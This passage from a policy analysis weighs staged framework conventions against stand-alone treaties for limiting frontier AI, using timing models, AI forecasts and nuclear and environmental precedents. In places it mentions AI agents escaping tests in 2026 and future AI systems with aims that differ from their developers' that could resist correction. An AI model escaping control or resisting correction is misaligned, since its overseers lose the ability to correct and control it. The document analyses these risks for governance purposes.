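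The Paris commitments are more practical than those of September. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results, and share information on serious incidents. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which the Council of Europe's convention largely exempts. Governments promised safe channels for employees who want to report dangers.

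None of this is binding international law, and the declaration does not call for a treaty. It refers to safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so its force depends on each country's laws. Some promises have broad qualifications, such as outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Still, common evaluation methods and incident reports would provide the kind of information that the air pollution regime gathered before its parties could agree on detailed limits. If the signatories keep their promises, negotiators of a later protocol would have much better evidence.

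Of these three initiatives, only Singapore's mentions a treaty, and Balakrishnan asked states only to explore one. The governments behind the other two may hope for binding law later but have not asked for it.

### The United States and China

The leading frontier developers are in the United States and China, and neither government signed the September appeal or the Paris Declaration. The two governments have stated different objections.

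The United States helped write the Council of Europe's convention and signed it in September 2024, under President Joe Biden. The Trump administration has been much more hostile to international rules on AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". Taken literally, this rules out the institution in the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, and certainly a council that could ban models. The American position in the November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons was consistent with Kratsios's statement.

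Kratsios objected to control by international bodies, but his objection does not rule out agreements between governments. President Trump told the General Assembly that same week in 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons using an AI verification system. Garekar also mentions early efforts by the United States and China in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI safety. An administration that rejects a UN convention might therefore accept a narrower deal with China, though neither country has publicly offered limits on its own frontier models.

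China is much more favourable to the UN. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It also opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to hold back other countries' AI, evidently a reference to American restrictions on advanced chips. It followed the initiative with an action plan in July 2025 and a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization.

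Chinese experts have developed the idea further. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a mostly Chinese group with a co-leader from the University of Cambridge, recommends a global system for AI safety centred on the UN and argues that export controls make other countries less willing to cooperate. The report is not government policy, but its main themes closely match those of the official documents.

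A state can support a UN institution without accepting binding limits. China could join a framework convention with general duties and a seat for every state, and still resist a protocol that capped its models or admitted inspectors. It might also insist on access to chips in return for limits, just as it joined the Montreal Protocol only after the parties had created a fund. The safety protocol that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose might instead deny computing power to states that stay outside it. At present, China would probably accept the first stage of a global convention and the United States probably would not, and there is no good evidence that either would accept the second stage.

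### Whether the UN has a mandate to negotiate

No UN body appears to have a mandate to negotiate a general treaty on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither has the task of drafting a treaty. The panel assesses evidence, and the dialogue lets governments and others discuss policy. The nearest thing to a mandate is the November 2026 decision to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, which does not extend to civilian models.

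The General Assembly could create a mandate for negotiations by resolution. In December 1990 it set up the committee that negotiated the climate convention, and states adopted the text seventeen months later. The Assembly can do this without American agreement. In December 2019 it voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on a cybercrime treaty that Russia had proposed and the United States and the EU opposed. Both then joined the negotiations, partly to keep others from writing the treaty without them, and the Assembly adopted the result without a vote in December 2024.

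A majority could start talks on an AI convention in the same way, and the United States might well decide it was safer to take part. Persuading it to accept the result would be harder. The United States did not sign the cybercrime convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025.

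## Would limits set in a later protocol arrive too late for frontier AI?

Even if the General Assembly started talks on an AI convention tomorrow, binding limits would probably be years away. In six earlier regimes, the first later protocol with substantive obligations entered into force a median of 12 years after the convention was adopted. Frontier models gain new capabilities within months, and some of the harm they could do may be irreparable. Critics of staging conclude that a protocol on frontier AI might take effect only after the event that states wanted it to prevent.

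The slowness of protocols is well documented, but people disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous and how permanent the harm would be. If dangerous capabilities are decades away, even a protocol as slow as Kyoto would probably be in time. If the harm is repairable, a late limit can still prevent much of it.

### The pace of frontier AI in late 2026

Some of the best evidence on the speed of AI development comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. The team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

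The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If the team is right, a negotiating timetable based on the current pace of AI could be out of date before delegates finish the first stage.

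The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. Other governments would have the same difficulty judging how fast AI is advancing unless a treaty gave inspectors a right to such data.

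Results in mathematics are a more public measure of speed. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results that AI systems helped produce in ten days of November 2026. The list includes a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove for 167 years, and solutions to several combinatorial conjectures by a 16-year-old student who ran her own AI pipeline from a laptop. By comparison, the expert group on autonomous weapons had ten days of formal meeting time in a year.

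### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts after METR published its findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

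Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. AGI means human-level ability across a broad range of mental tasks.

These forecasts can change a lot within a year. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. METR's figures implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a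 4% chance of that speedup by November.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. Stretching Hassabis's two to three years by the same factor would give two to nine years, though Todd's rule comes from much shorter forecasts.

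The main disagreement is about AI's effects more than its capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a transformative technology like electricity and the internet, not a separate superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect capabilities to improve quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society changes. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years.

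Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap in AI performance between tasks with easily checked answers, such as proofs, and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out AI research and write papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. This is a reason for caution about METR's estimate, because much of it comes from tasks with clear answers.

The view that AI's effects will be slow is more reassuring about some dangers than others. Of the dangers Balakrishnan named, economic disruption depends on millions of organisations adopting AI, which could well take longer than putting a protocol in place. But an AI system could escape control during a test, or help a terrorist make a weapon, without being widely adopted. Kapoor and colleagues would respond to these dangers mainly with better defences across society, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely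 available. If such models do remain available, a limit on new ones will be less useful, however early it comes.

### A simple timing model

A short calculation shows how much depends on the forecasts. Let M be the median time until a dangerous capability arrives, T the time until limits bind, and q the chance that states ever agree on them. Suppose also that the hazard is constant, meaning that in each year the capability has the same chance of arriving if it has not arrived already. After M years there is then a one-half chance that it has still not arrived, after 2M years a one-quarter chance, and after T years a chance of 2^(−T/M). Therefore:

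chance that limits bind in time = q × 2^(−T/M)

The table sets q = 1, as if agreement were certain, and uses the times from the adoption of the conventions to the entry into force of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols.

| Median time to the capability (M) | Ozone-like protocol (T = 3.8 years) | Kyoto-like protocol (T = 12.8 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 27% | 1% |
| 5 years | 59% | 17% |
| 10 years | 77% | 41% |
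| 20 years | 88% | 64% |

An M of two years is longer than some forecasters would choose. If AI becomes dangerous when it outperforms top experts, and the hazard is constant, a 35% chance of that happening before 2028 implies an M of about 1.8 years, and a 65% chance implies about nine months. With an M of nine months, even an ozone-like protocol has only a 3% chance of being in time. But AI might become dangerous before it outperforms top experts, or only at a higher level of ability.

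The table overstates the chance that a later protocol's limits would arrive in time. Limits can apply well after a protocol enters into force, and the first limits applied 4.3 years after the ozone convention and nearly 16 years after the climate convention. With those times and an M of two years, the chances fall to 23% and 0.4%. States would also have to negotiate the AI convention itself. If that took seventeen months, as the climate convention did, an ozone-like protocol's chance of entering into force in time would fall from 27% to 16%. Agreement is also far from certain, so all of these figures should be multiplied by the probability of agreement, q, which is below 1.

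The same formula gives a test for choosing between designs. Let the staged design have a chance of agreement qₛ and a delay Tₛ, and a stand-alone treaty have qₐ and Tₐ. Staging is better if

qₛ × 2^(−Tₛ/M) > qₐ × 2^(−Tₐ/M)

which rearranges to

qₛ / qₐ > 2^((Tₛ − Tₐ)/M)

In other words, staging has to multiply the chance of agreement by more than 2^(extra delay/M).

Suppose that staging adds three years, the most it can account for in the climate regime. To match a stand-alone treaty, staging then has to make agreement only 1.2 times as likely if M is ten years, but 2.8 times as likely if M is two years. The latter is impossible if a stand-alone treaty already has a better than 35% chance. If the chance is 20% for a stand-alone treaty and 50% for a staged one, staging is better only when M is longer than about 2.3 years.

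Someone unsure about M should average the chances of acting in time under each value of M, rather than average the values themselves. If M is equally likely to be two years or ten, a limit that binds after 3.8 years has a 52% chance of being in time, and one that binds after 6.8 years has a 36% chance. Staging then has to make agreement only 1.4 times as likely to make up for the delay, because most of the chance of success comes from the ten-year case, where three more years reduce the chance relatively little. Uncertainty about AI timelines therefore strengthens the case for staging, even though the chance of acting in time is lower than if M were certainly ten years.

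### Irreversible harm and the value of late limits

The formula treats a late limit as worthless, which is correct only if the capability leads to a single irreversible disaster. If a late limit is instead worth half as much as a timely one, and M is two years, the ozone-like protocol has 63% of the value of a timely limit and the Kyoto-like protocol has 51%. The slower protocol would then have to be only 1.25 times as likely to be agreed for the two to be equally good, compared with about 23 times if late limits were worthless. The delay argument therefore depends at least as much on whether the harm can be undone as on when AI becomes dangerous.

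Villalobos and Maas think that harm from AI may be harder to repair than ozone depletion or climate change. The ozone layer could recover even though states acted late, because the damage was gradual and the chemicals eventually leave the atmosphere. Much of the harm from climate change is permanent on a human timescale, but every tonne of emissions avoided still reduces future warming.

Some AI harms can be at least partly repaired. A government can compensate workers who lose their jobs, and a company can usually restore a hacked system. Other harms are much harder to reverse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no treaty can recall every copy. Theft has the same effect. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

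Loss of control could be the hardest harm to reverse. Lifland and colleagues fear that a company will build more capable systems using an AI system that does research and has different aims from its developers. If the new systems could resist correction, a limit adopted afterwards would have little effect. Loss of control has never happened on a large scale, so nobody knows how much of the harm people could repair. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the risk of human extinction from unrestricted AI development to the risks from nuclear and biological weapons. A government that accepts this comparison has good reason to place little value on late limits, but one worried mainly about employment does not.

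The calculation also leaves out what the first stage could achieve by itself. If states ratified the convention as quickly as they did the climate convention, in just under two years, it would have about even odds of entering into force before the capability arrived, even with an M of two years. It might prevent some harm without any binding limit if it set up a body that could evaluate models or required developers to report serious incidents. General duties to take appropriate measures would probably add much less.

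Assuming a constant hazard is also a simplification. If AI research is accelerating, the risk is probably low at first and then rises, so a treaty that binds just before the rise is much more valuable than one that binds just after it. The delay can also depend on events. A frightening accident that falls short of disaster could make governments agree faster, as the ozone hole probably did. AI agents' escapes from tests in 2026 led twenty-one leaders and ministers to issue an appeal within months, but they did not call for a treaty in it.

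### When the alternative is no treaty

Supporters of staging can reply that if a stand-alone treaty has no chance of agreement, any chance of a protocol is an improvement, however late it comes. Villalobos and Maas think a framework convention may be the only tractable option, given rivalry between states and uncertainty about AI's capabilities.

This reply justifies choosing staging but does not show that staging would succeed. If a staged design had a 50% chance of leading to an ozone-like protocol and M were two years, the limits would have only a 13% chance of arriving in time. States with no better option should still choose staging, but should not rely on it.

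Staging also probably doesn't raise the chance of agreement on limits very much. It makes the first treaty easier to conclude, but the limits still need the consent of much the same governments that would have refused them in a stand-alone treaty, so something has to change their position between the stages. In the ozone regime, American producers came to support limits and the scientific evidence grew stronger. Evidence about AI may also grow stronger, but the commercial and military value of frontier models is growing too, which could make the governments of the countries that develop them less willing to accept limits.

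### Limits on the wrong quantity

Negotiators who act early may limit the wrong thing. Many proposals would cap the computing power used to train a model, because computing power is easier to measure than capability. Finke points out that such a cap would not stop progress, since developers would continue to improve their data and algorithms. If these improvements halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, then three years after the treaty was signed, a model trained at the cap would be as capable as one that would have needed eight times the cap at signing.

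A cap could also last too long, preventing useful work that researchers had since learned to do safely. Finke examined eight arms control and environmental regimes and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. A fixed expiry date would be easy to verify, but developers who expected the cap to lapse could prepare to expand before it did. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might disagree with its conclusions.

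Finke recommends limiting development for a fixed period, after which an organisation created at the start would specify when it was safe to continue. This reverses the order of a framework convention, since states would accept a crude limit at once and leave the more precise rules for later. They could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a period chosen because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. By comparison, even a new annex to the ozone convention needs six months to take effect.

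Whether a crude early limit is better than an accurate later one again depends on M. If the accurate limit would take three more years, the crude one is better as long as its chance of working is greater than 2^(−3/M), which is 35% for an M of two years and 81% for an M of ten. This assumes that a failed early limit would not prevent a better one later, which may be too optimistic for a treaty that is hard to amend. The risk of choosing the wrong measure is therefore a good reason to wait if one expects slow progress, but a much weaker one if one expects a dangerous capability within two years.

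### Domestic law in the meantime

Governments can regulate companies on their own territory without waiting for a treaty, as the United States did with CFC sprays. Nearly all the leading frontier developers are in the United States and China, so those two governments could, between them, impose limits on these developers through domestic law.

Each country has a reason not to halt frontier development first. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States halted alone and China continued at the same pace, the lead would disappear in about seven months, so a unilateral halt would be hard to maintain for as long as a protocol takes. Theft or published research could shorten that period. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless consider an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement ideal, which would require governments or companies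 to act before any treaty existed.

Other domestic measures would reduce a country's lead much less. Developers can protect their weights from theft, test models before using them internally and report incidents without stopping work. The EU already requires developers to evaluate models that pose systemic risk. Governments can also strengthen their defences against cyberattacks and disease outbreaks, which is close to the resilience that Kapoor and colleagues consider the most neglected part of AI policy. Such measures could delay or reduce the harm from a dangerous capability even if they did not delay its arrival. They seem to be the best answer to the delay argument where the danger is misuse, but defences against misuse would help less if a developer lost control of its own system.

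### Do weak treaties displace strong ones?

A weak convention could make the delay worse if it reduced the pressure for binding limits. Villalobos and Maas warn that some governments might treat the convention's general duties as the most they have to do. If they did, adopting the convention would lower the chance of a stand-alone treaty in the timing model, so states would lose something even if a protocol eventually followed.

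*The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) models why governments choose weak treaties. In the model, a government negotiates an environmental treaty with a sanction for non-compliance and then faces an election. The winner decides whether to comply or accept the sanction. The treaty is strong if the sanction is large enough to make whichever party wins comply, and weak if only the greener party would.

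For example, suppose compliance costs the green party 4 units, the median voter 6 and the brown party 8. If the sanction for not complying is 10, both parties would comply, so the treaty gives voters no reason to prefer either. If the sanction is 7, only the green party would comply. The median voter would rather comply at a cost of 6 than face a sanction of 7, so leans towards the greens. If the sanction is 5, still only the greens would comply, but the median voter would rather accept the sanction, so leans towards the browns. A government of either party can therefore gain votes by negotiating a suitably weak treaty, but would gain none from a strong one.

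Battaglini and Harstad show that if governments care enough about re-election, they always choose a weak treaty, even when a strong one would be better for their countries. They may also sign a weak treaty when having none would be better, and promise larger cuts than they otherwise would, because the treaty might not be carried out in full. Forty years of data on environmental treaties across many countries are consistent with these predictions, though Battaglini and Harstad call this evidence preliminary.

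The model supports only part of the criticism of framework conventions. It explains why a government might prefer a weak treaty to a strong one, but it does not show whether signing the weak treaty reduces public demand for a stronger one later. It also fits a protocol with a target and a weak sanction, such as Kyoto, better than a convention with only general duties, which gives political parties little to disagree about at an election. And it assumes competitive elections, so it has little bearing on China.

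Studies of air pollution protocols suggest that a second stage can be weak for the same reasons as the first. Battaglini and Harstad cite studies that found no effect from either sulphur protocol, and one by Vollenweider (2013) that found no net environmental benefit from the Gothenburg Protocol. A similarly ineffective AI protocol would not help even if it arrived in time.

Evidence from other regimes is mixed. States agreed on cuts within thirty months of the ozone convention, so the convention did not visibly relieve the pressure for them. Downs found that soft agreements achieved less than strict ones. This may be because soft agreements relieve pressure for stricter ones, or because governments choose soft agreements for harder problems. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare similar problems with and without a weak treaty, and such pairs are hard to find.

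The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is probably the best example of displacement, because Russia could point to the existing forum as a reason not to discuss autonomous weapons elsewhere. Supporters of a ban might not have agreed on a treaty elsewhere either, but the bans on landmines and cluster munitions each took no more than about a year and a half once their supporters stopped waiting for the CCW.

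## Would one detailed treaty among a few states be faster?

Protocols are slow, but that is a reason to avoid staging only if another route would produce binding limits sooner. The main alternative is a stand-alone treaty that the states hosting frontier AI would conclude first and others would join later. Researchers have worked out what such a treaty might contain, and earlier security treaties give a rough idea of how long it might take.

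### Three proposals for AI

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty", under which developers could keep building more capable models as long as government evaluators found the risk acceptable. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set a threshold of computing power. They would evaluate each model above it during development, and other auditors would check the developer's security and management. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, its government would have to make sure the developer paused. To check on each other, governments would trace chip sales, look for data centres by satellite, require cloud companies to report customers' use of computing power, and allow inspections.

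This treaty would rely heavily on the institutes' judgement. Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold open, and the thresholds they found in other proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. They also report that the British institute does not consider its tests good enough to certify a system as safe. They think the United States and China must both join for the treaty to work, but an institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country, so each would have to trust the other's evaluators.

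The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, has published a much stricter draft. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set these limits:

| Operations used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
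| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the training in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, except for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars that the treaty's technical body authorises |

The draft also bans using more than 10²³ operations to further train an existing model. These limits are well below the amounts used to train frontier models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

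To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones, and move every cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, they would need about four years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, so a secret run above the ban's threshold would be impractical on one small cluster. But they would reach 10²² operations in about two weeks, so the approval rule for medium-sized runs would be much harder to enforce.

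In Scher and colleagues' proposal, the United States and China would form an executive council that decides by consensus. Because the council must approve short-notice inspections of suspected sites, either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The proposal partly compensates for this by having each country run its own intelligence effort and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

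Finke assumes a similar cap on computing power, with the NATO countries and China as parties, and focuses on how the cap should end. The treaty would last five years, and the conditions for relaxing the cap would have to address AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it expire. A state that disliked the cap could therefore end it by refusing to agree, so Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen subset of parties might be enough.

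The terms for leaving also differ. Finke's proposal requires four months' notice, which would let the parties respond if an outsider began to catch up. Scher and colleagues require twelve months, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. That would make the limits more durable once in force, but a government unsure about the danger might hesitate to accept terms so hard to reverse.

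### How long security treaties have taken

The next table covers three treaties that contained binding limits from the start. The last column measures time from an earlier stage of the diplomacy: the first test ban talks in May 1955, a UN resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons in December 1961, and the creation of a working group on chemical weapons in March 1980.

| Treaty | Serious negotiation began | Entry into force | Years | Years including earlier diplomacy |
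|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | July 1963 | October 1963 | 0.2 | 8.4 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1965 | March 1970 | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | April 1984 | April 1997 | 13.0 | 17.1 |

Staged regimes seem to take a similar amount of time, counting from when governments began work on the framework. Binding limits on CFCs entered into force seven years after the first meeting of the ozone working group, and the Kyoto Protocol just over fourteen years after the UN set up the climate negotiating committee. Stand-alone treaties are therefore not clearly faster, although three treaties are too few to show much and the problems were very different.

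### Why the test ban was quick

The partial test ban prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. American, British and Soviet delegations began negotiating in Moscow on 15 July 1963, according to The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963), and they had a text by 25 July. Only those three countries had to ratify the treaty for it to enter into force, as the text in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* shows, and it did so on 10 October.

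The main obstacle to a test ban had been inspections. The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy, while American military leaders feared that the Soviets would cheat without them (Kimball and Boese 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). The dispute mattered mostly for underground tests, because other countries could detect tests in the atmosphere from a distance. The negotiators removed the need for inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty (JFK Library, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

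They also had eight years of earlier talks to draw on, which had "greatly reduced areas of disagreement", according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a history of the negotiations. But preparation alone doesn't explain the timing, because Moscow had refused a ban on atmospheric tests when President Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, offered one in September 1961. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and public fear of radioactive fallout then made both superpowers more eager for an agreement.

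The treaty left the arms race largely intact. Kennedy won his military chiefs' support by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests, which continued for three decades. France and China did not join, and tested above ground until 1974 and 1980. Kimball and Boese also think that ending the most visible tests reduced public pressure for a full ban, and the National Security Archive considers the treaty a failure in this respect. States adopted a full ban only in 1996, and it has never entered into force. A narrow treaty can thus leave the hardest part of the problem to a second stage, as a framework convention does.

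### Verification and the slower treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons and obliged all other parties not to acquire them. A conference of eighteen nations worked mainly on this treaty from the end of July 1965 until April 1968, according to *The Nonproliferation Treaty* (2009). NATO (2000) dates the first American draft to 17 August 1965. The negotiators saved time by leaving inspection details to later agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

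The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has detailed inspection rules, took much longer. NACWC's *Genesis and Historical Development*, an Indian government history, notes that the conference negotiating it had grown to forty members. In April 1984 the United States presented a draft with regular on-site inspections. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, records that the Soviet Union immediately dismissed the draft, though it became the basis for the negotiations. The Soviet Union accepted mandatory short-notice inspections only in 1987. The conference adopted the convention in September 1992, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

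A detailed treaty can take years even with few negotiators. Only the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, yet it took nine years of intermittent talks and entered into force more than three years after signature. By contrast, five naval powers agreed on detailed limits for warships in less than three months, in 1922. Their treaty had no inspections, and Finke notes that several of them later violated its spirit or its terms.

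A ban on large AI training runs is closer to a ban on underground nuclear tests than to one on atmospheric tests, because it would be hard to verify from a distance. Satellites can find a large data centre by its heat, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. Scher and colleagues therefore expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first. If governments wanted to agree on an AI treaty as quickly as they did on the test ban, they would probably have to limit something more visible, such as the construction of very large data centres. That limit would be cruder and would not cover the large centres that already exist.

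Verification could decide whether a treaty comes in time. If the median time until a dangerous capability is two years, the timing formula gives a treaty as quick as the test ban a 92% chance of being in time, compared with 20% for one as slow as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and 1% for one as slow as the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### States outside the treaty

The first objection to a small treaty is that another country may build the AI its members have agreed not to build. Even if the United States and China both paused, Scher and colleagues expect the next country to catch up in a couple of years unless the two enforced the limits worldwide. The test ban was still useful despite French and Chinese tests, because ending the superpowers' atmospheric tests greatly reduced fallout. But if a single superintelligent system could cause a global catastrophe, as Scher and colleagues believe,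 one outsider that built such a system would be enough to defeat an AI treaty.

They would respond first by denying AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. This is more practical than for most technologies, because very few companies can make advanced chips. But the United States and China don't control the whole supply chain. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and a Dutch company makes essential equipment, so the treaty would need their cooperation from the start. Since most countries do not recognise Taiwan as a state, Scher and colleagues suggest that it follow the rules without joining, as it does with nuclear inspections.

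If this failed, the draft would allow any party to sabotage or attack AI facilities as a last resort, including those of countries that never joined. The draft justifies this as self-defence, which is a weak legal basis because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state outside it, and most international lawyers reject self-defence against a threat that is not yet imminent. Attacking a nuclear-armed country could also start the kind of war that the treaty is partly meant to prevent. The threat might still deter a weak country, but the main protection would have to come from controlling chips and bringing other countries in quickly.

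### Countries without a say

Governments that had no part in writing the rules may refuse them. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some warn that a club of technologically advanced states would deepen global inequality. One of the 43, by Boudreaux and others, examines the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and others argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

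India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It objected that the nuclear powers wanted to restrict others without accepting limits on their own arsenals, according to *NPT@50*, from the Indian research institute IDSA. The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem because its ban also applies to American and Chinese developers. But the United States and China could amend the treaty for everyone by agreement between themselves, and their inspectors would have to approve medium-sized training runs in every member state. A country such as India or France could accept the limits and still refuse to give two rivals that much control.

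Wider consultation need not take long if the main powers already agree. In May 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union took their joint draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the UN General Assembly. They accepted several amendments from countries without nuclear weapons and had a final text the same month. Offering money and technology could also help. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share of AI's benefits the most promising incentives.

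Countries can also join later. The test ban is open to every state, and Kimball and Boese counted 124 parties. Downs found that strict agreements among a few states attracted many more members, which also supports starting small. But accession can be very slow. China and France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, more than two decades after it entered into force, and joining that late would be useless if outsiders could catch up on AI in two years.

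### Limits that age

Better algorithms would weaken the MIRI draft's limits, as they would any cap on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years the ban would have to start at about 3.7 × 10²² operations instead of 10²⁴ to have the same effect. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from sixteen chips to less than one, which would bring some ordinary computers under inspection.

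The draft therefore bans research that would make AI training more efficient. This may be its most intrusive provision, and compliance is hard to verify because a few researchers can work on an idea without a data centre. Scher and colleagues think monitoring is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But monitoring those staff would probably cover less of the research if AI systems did more of it themselves. This concern is pressing because METR has evidence that AI is already speeding up work at Anthropic.

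A detailed treaty can also allow frequent revision. Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes change the threshold, and some researchers they cite recommend doing so every couple of months. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change it at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. These procedures are much faster than ratifying a new protocol, and they let a stand-alone treaty leave technical details for later without postponing its first binding limit.

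Revising a treaty cannot undo the release of a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues designed their draft to stop such models from being trained. They say that if one already exists, governments will also have to control how people run it. That would require more intrusive monitoring and probably a longer negotiation. A detailed draft written in 2025 may therefore need substantial changes before governments are ready to use it.

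### When a small treaty is the better route

A small treaty is likely to be faster if the United States and China both want a limit and know how to check compliance. Neither government has offered limits on its own frontier models, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement they propose does not exist. If a serious accident changed this, bringing almost two hundred states into the first round of talks would be hard to justify. The two governments could start with a limit they could verify, provided the chip-supplying countries cooperated, and then invite others to join.

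Preparation would then matter a great deal. Scher and colleagues recommend that governments start now to track chips, fund trials of verification methods and set up a hotline between Washington and Beijing. Their appendix sketches how states could begin with a joint declaration, move on to confidential reports on advanced systems and advance notice of large training runs, and only then agree to binding limits. So even the strictest of the three proposals might come about in stages, though the early stages would involve mainly two countries.

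Staging is more useful while one of the two powers refuses limits but is willing to talk. Under a wider framework, countries could gather evidence and develop common ways to test models, and those outside the two powers could have a voice. A smaller group could still adopt its own limits, unless a consensus rule required it to wait for permission. If neither power will discuss limits at all, a small treaty without them could still restrict AI development on its members' territory, but it would not cover most frontier development.

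## Can a framework convention be written so that binding limits do not wait?

The case for a wider convention would be stronger if its limits could come sooner than usual. Negotiators have several ways to bring them forward, and states have tried most of these in other fields, with very mixed results.

### The hybrid convention

Villalobos and Maas suggest three features for their hybrid convention besides binding limits on the points already agreed. It would list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. An institution would start checking compliance at once, using basic methods that the COP could improve without a protocol. States that met the treaty's standards would get better access to other members' markets or to the benefits of AI.

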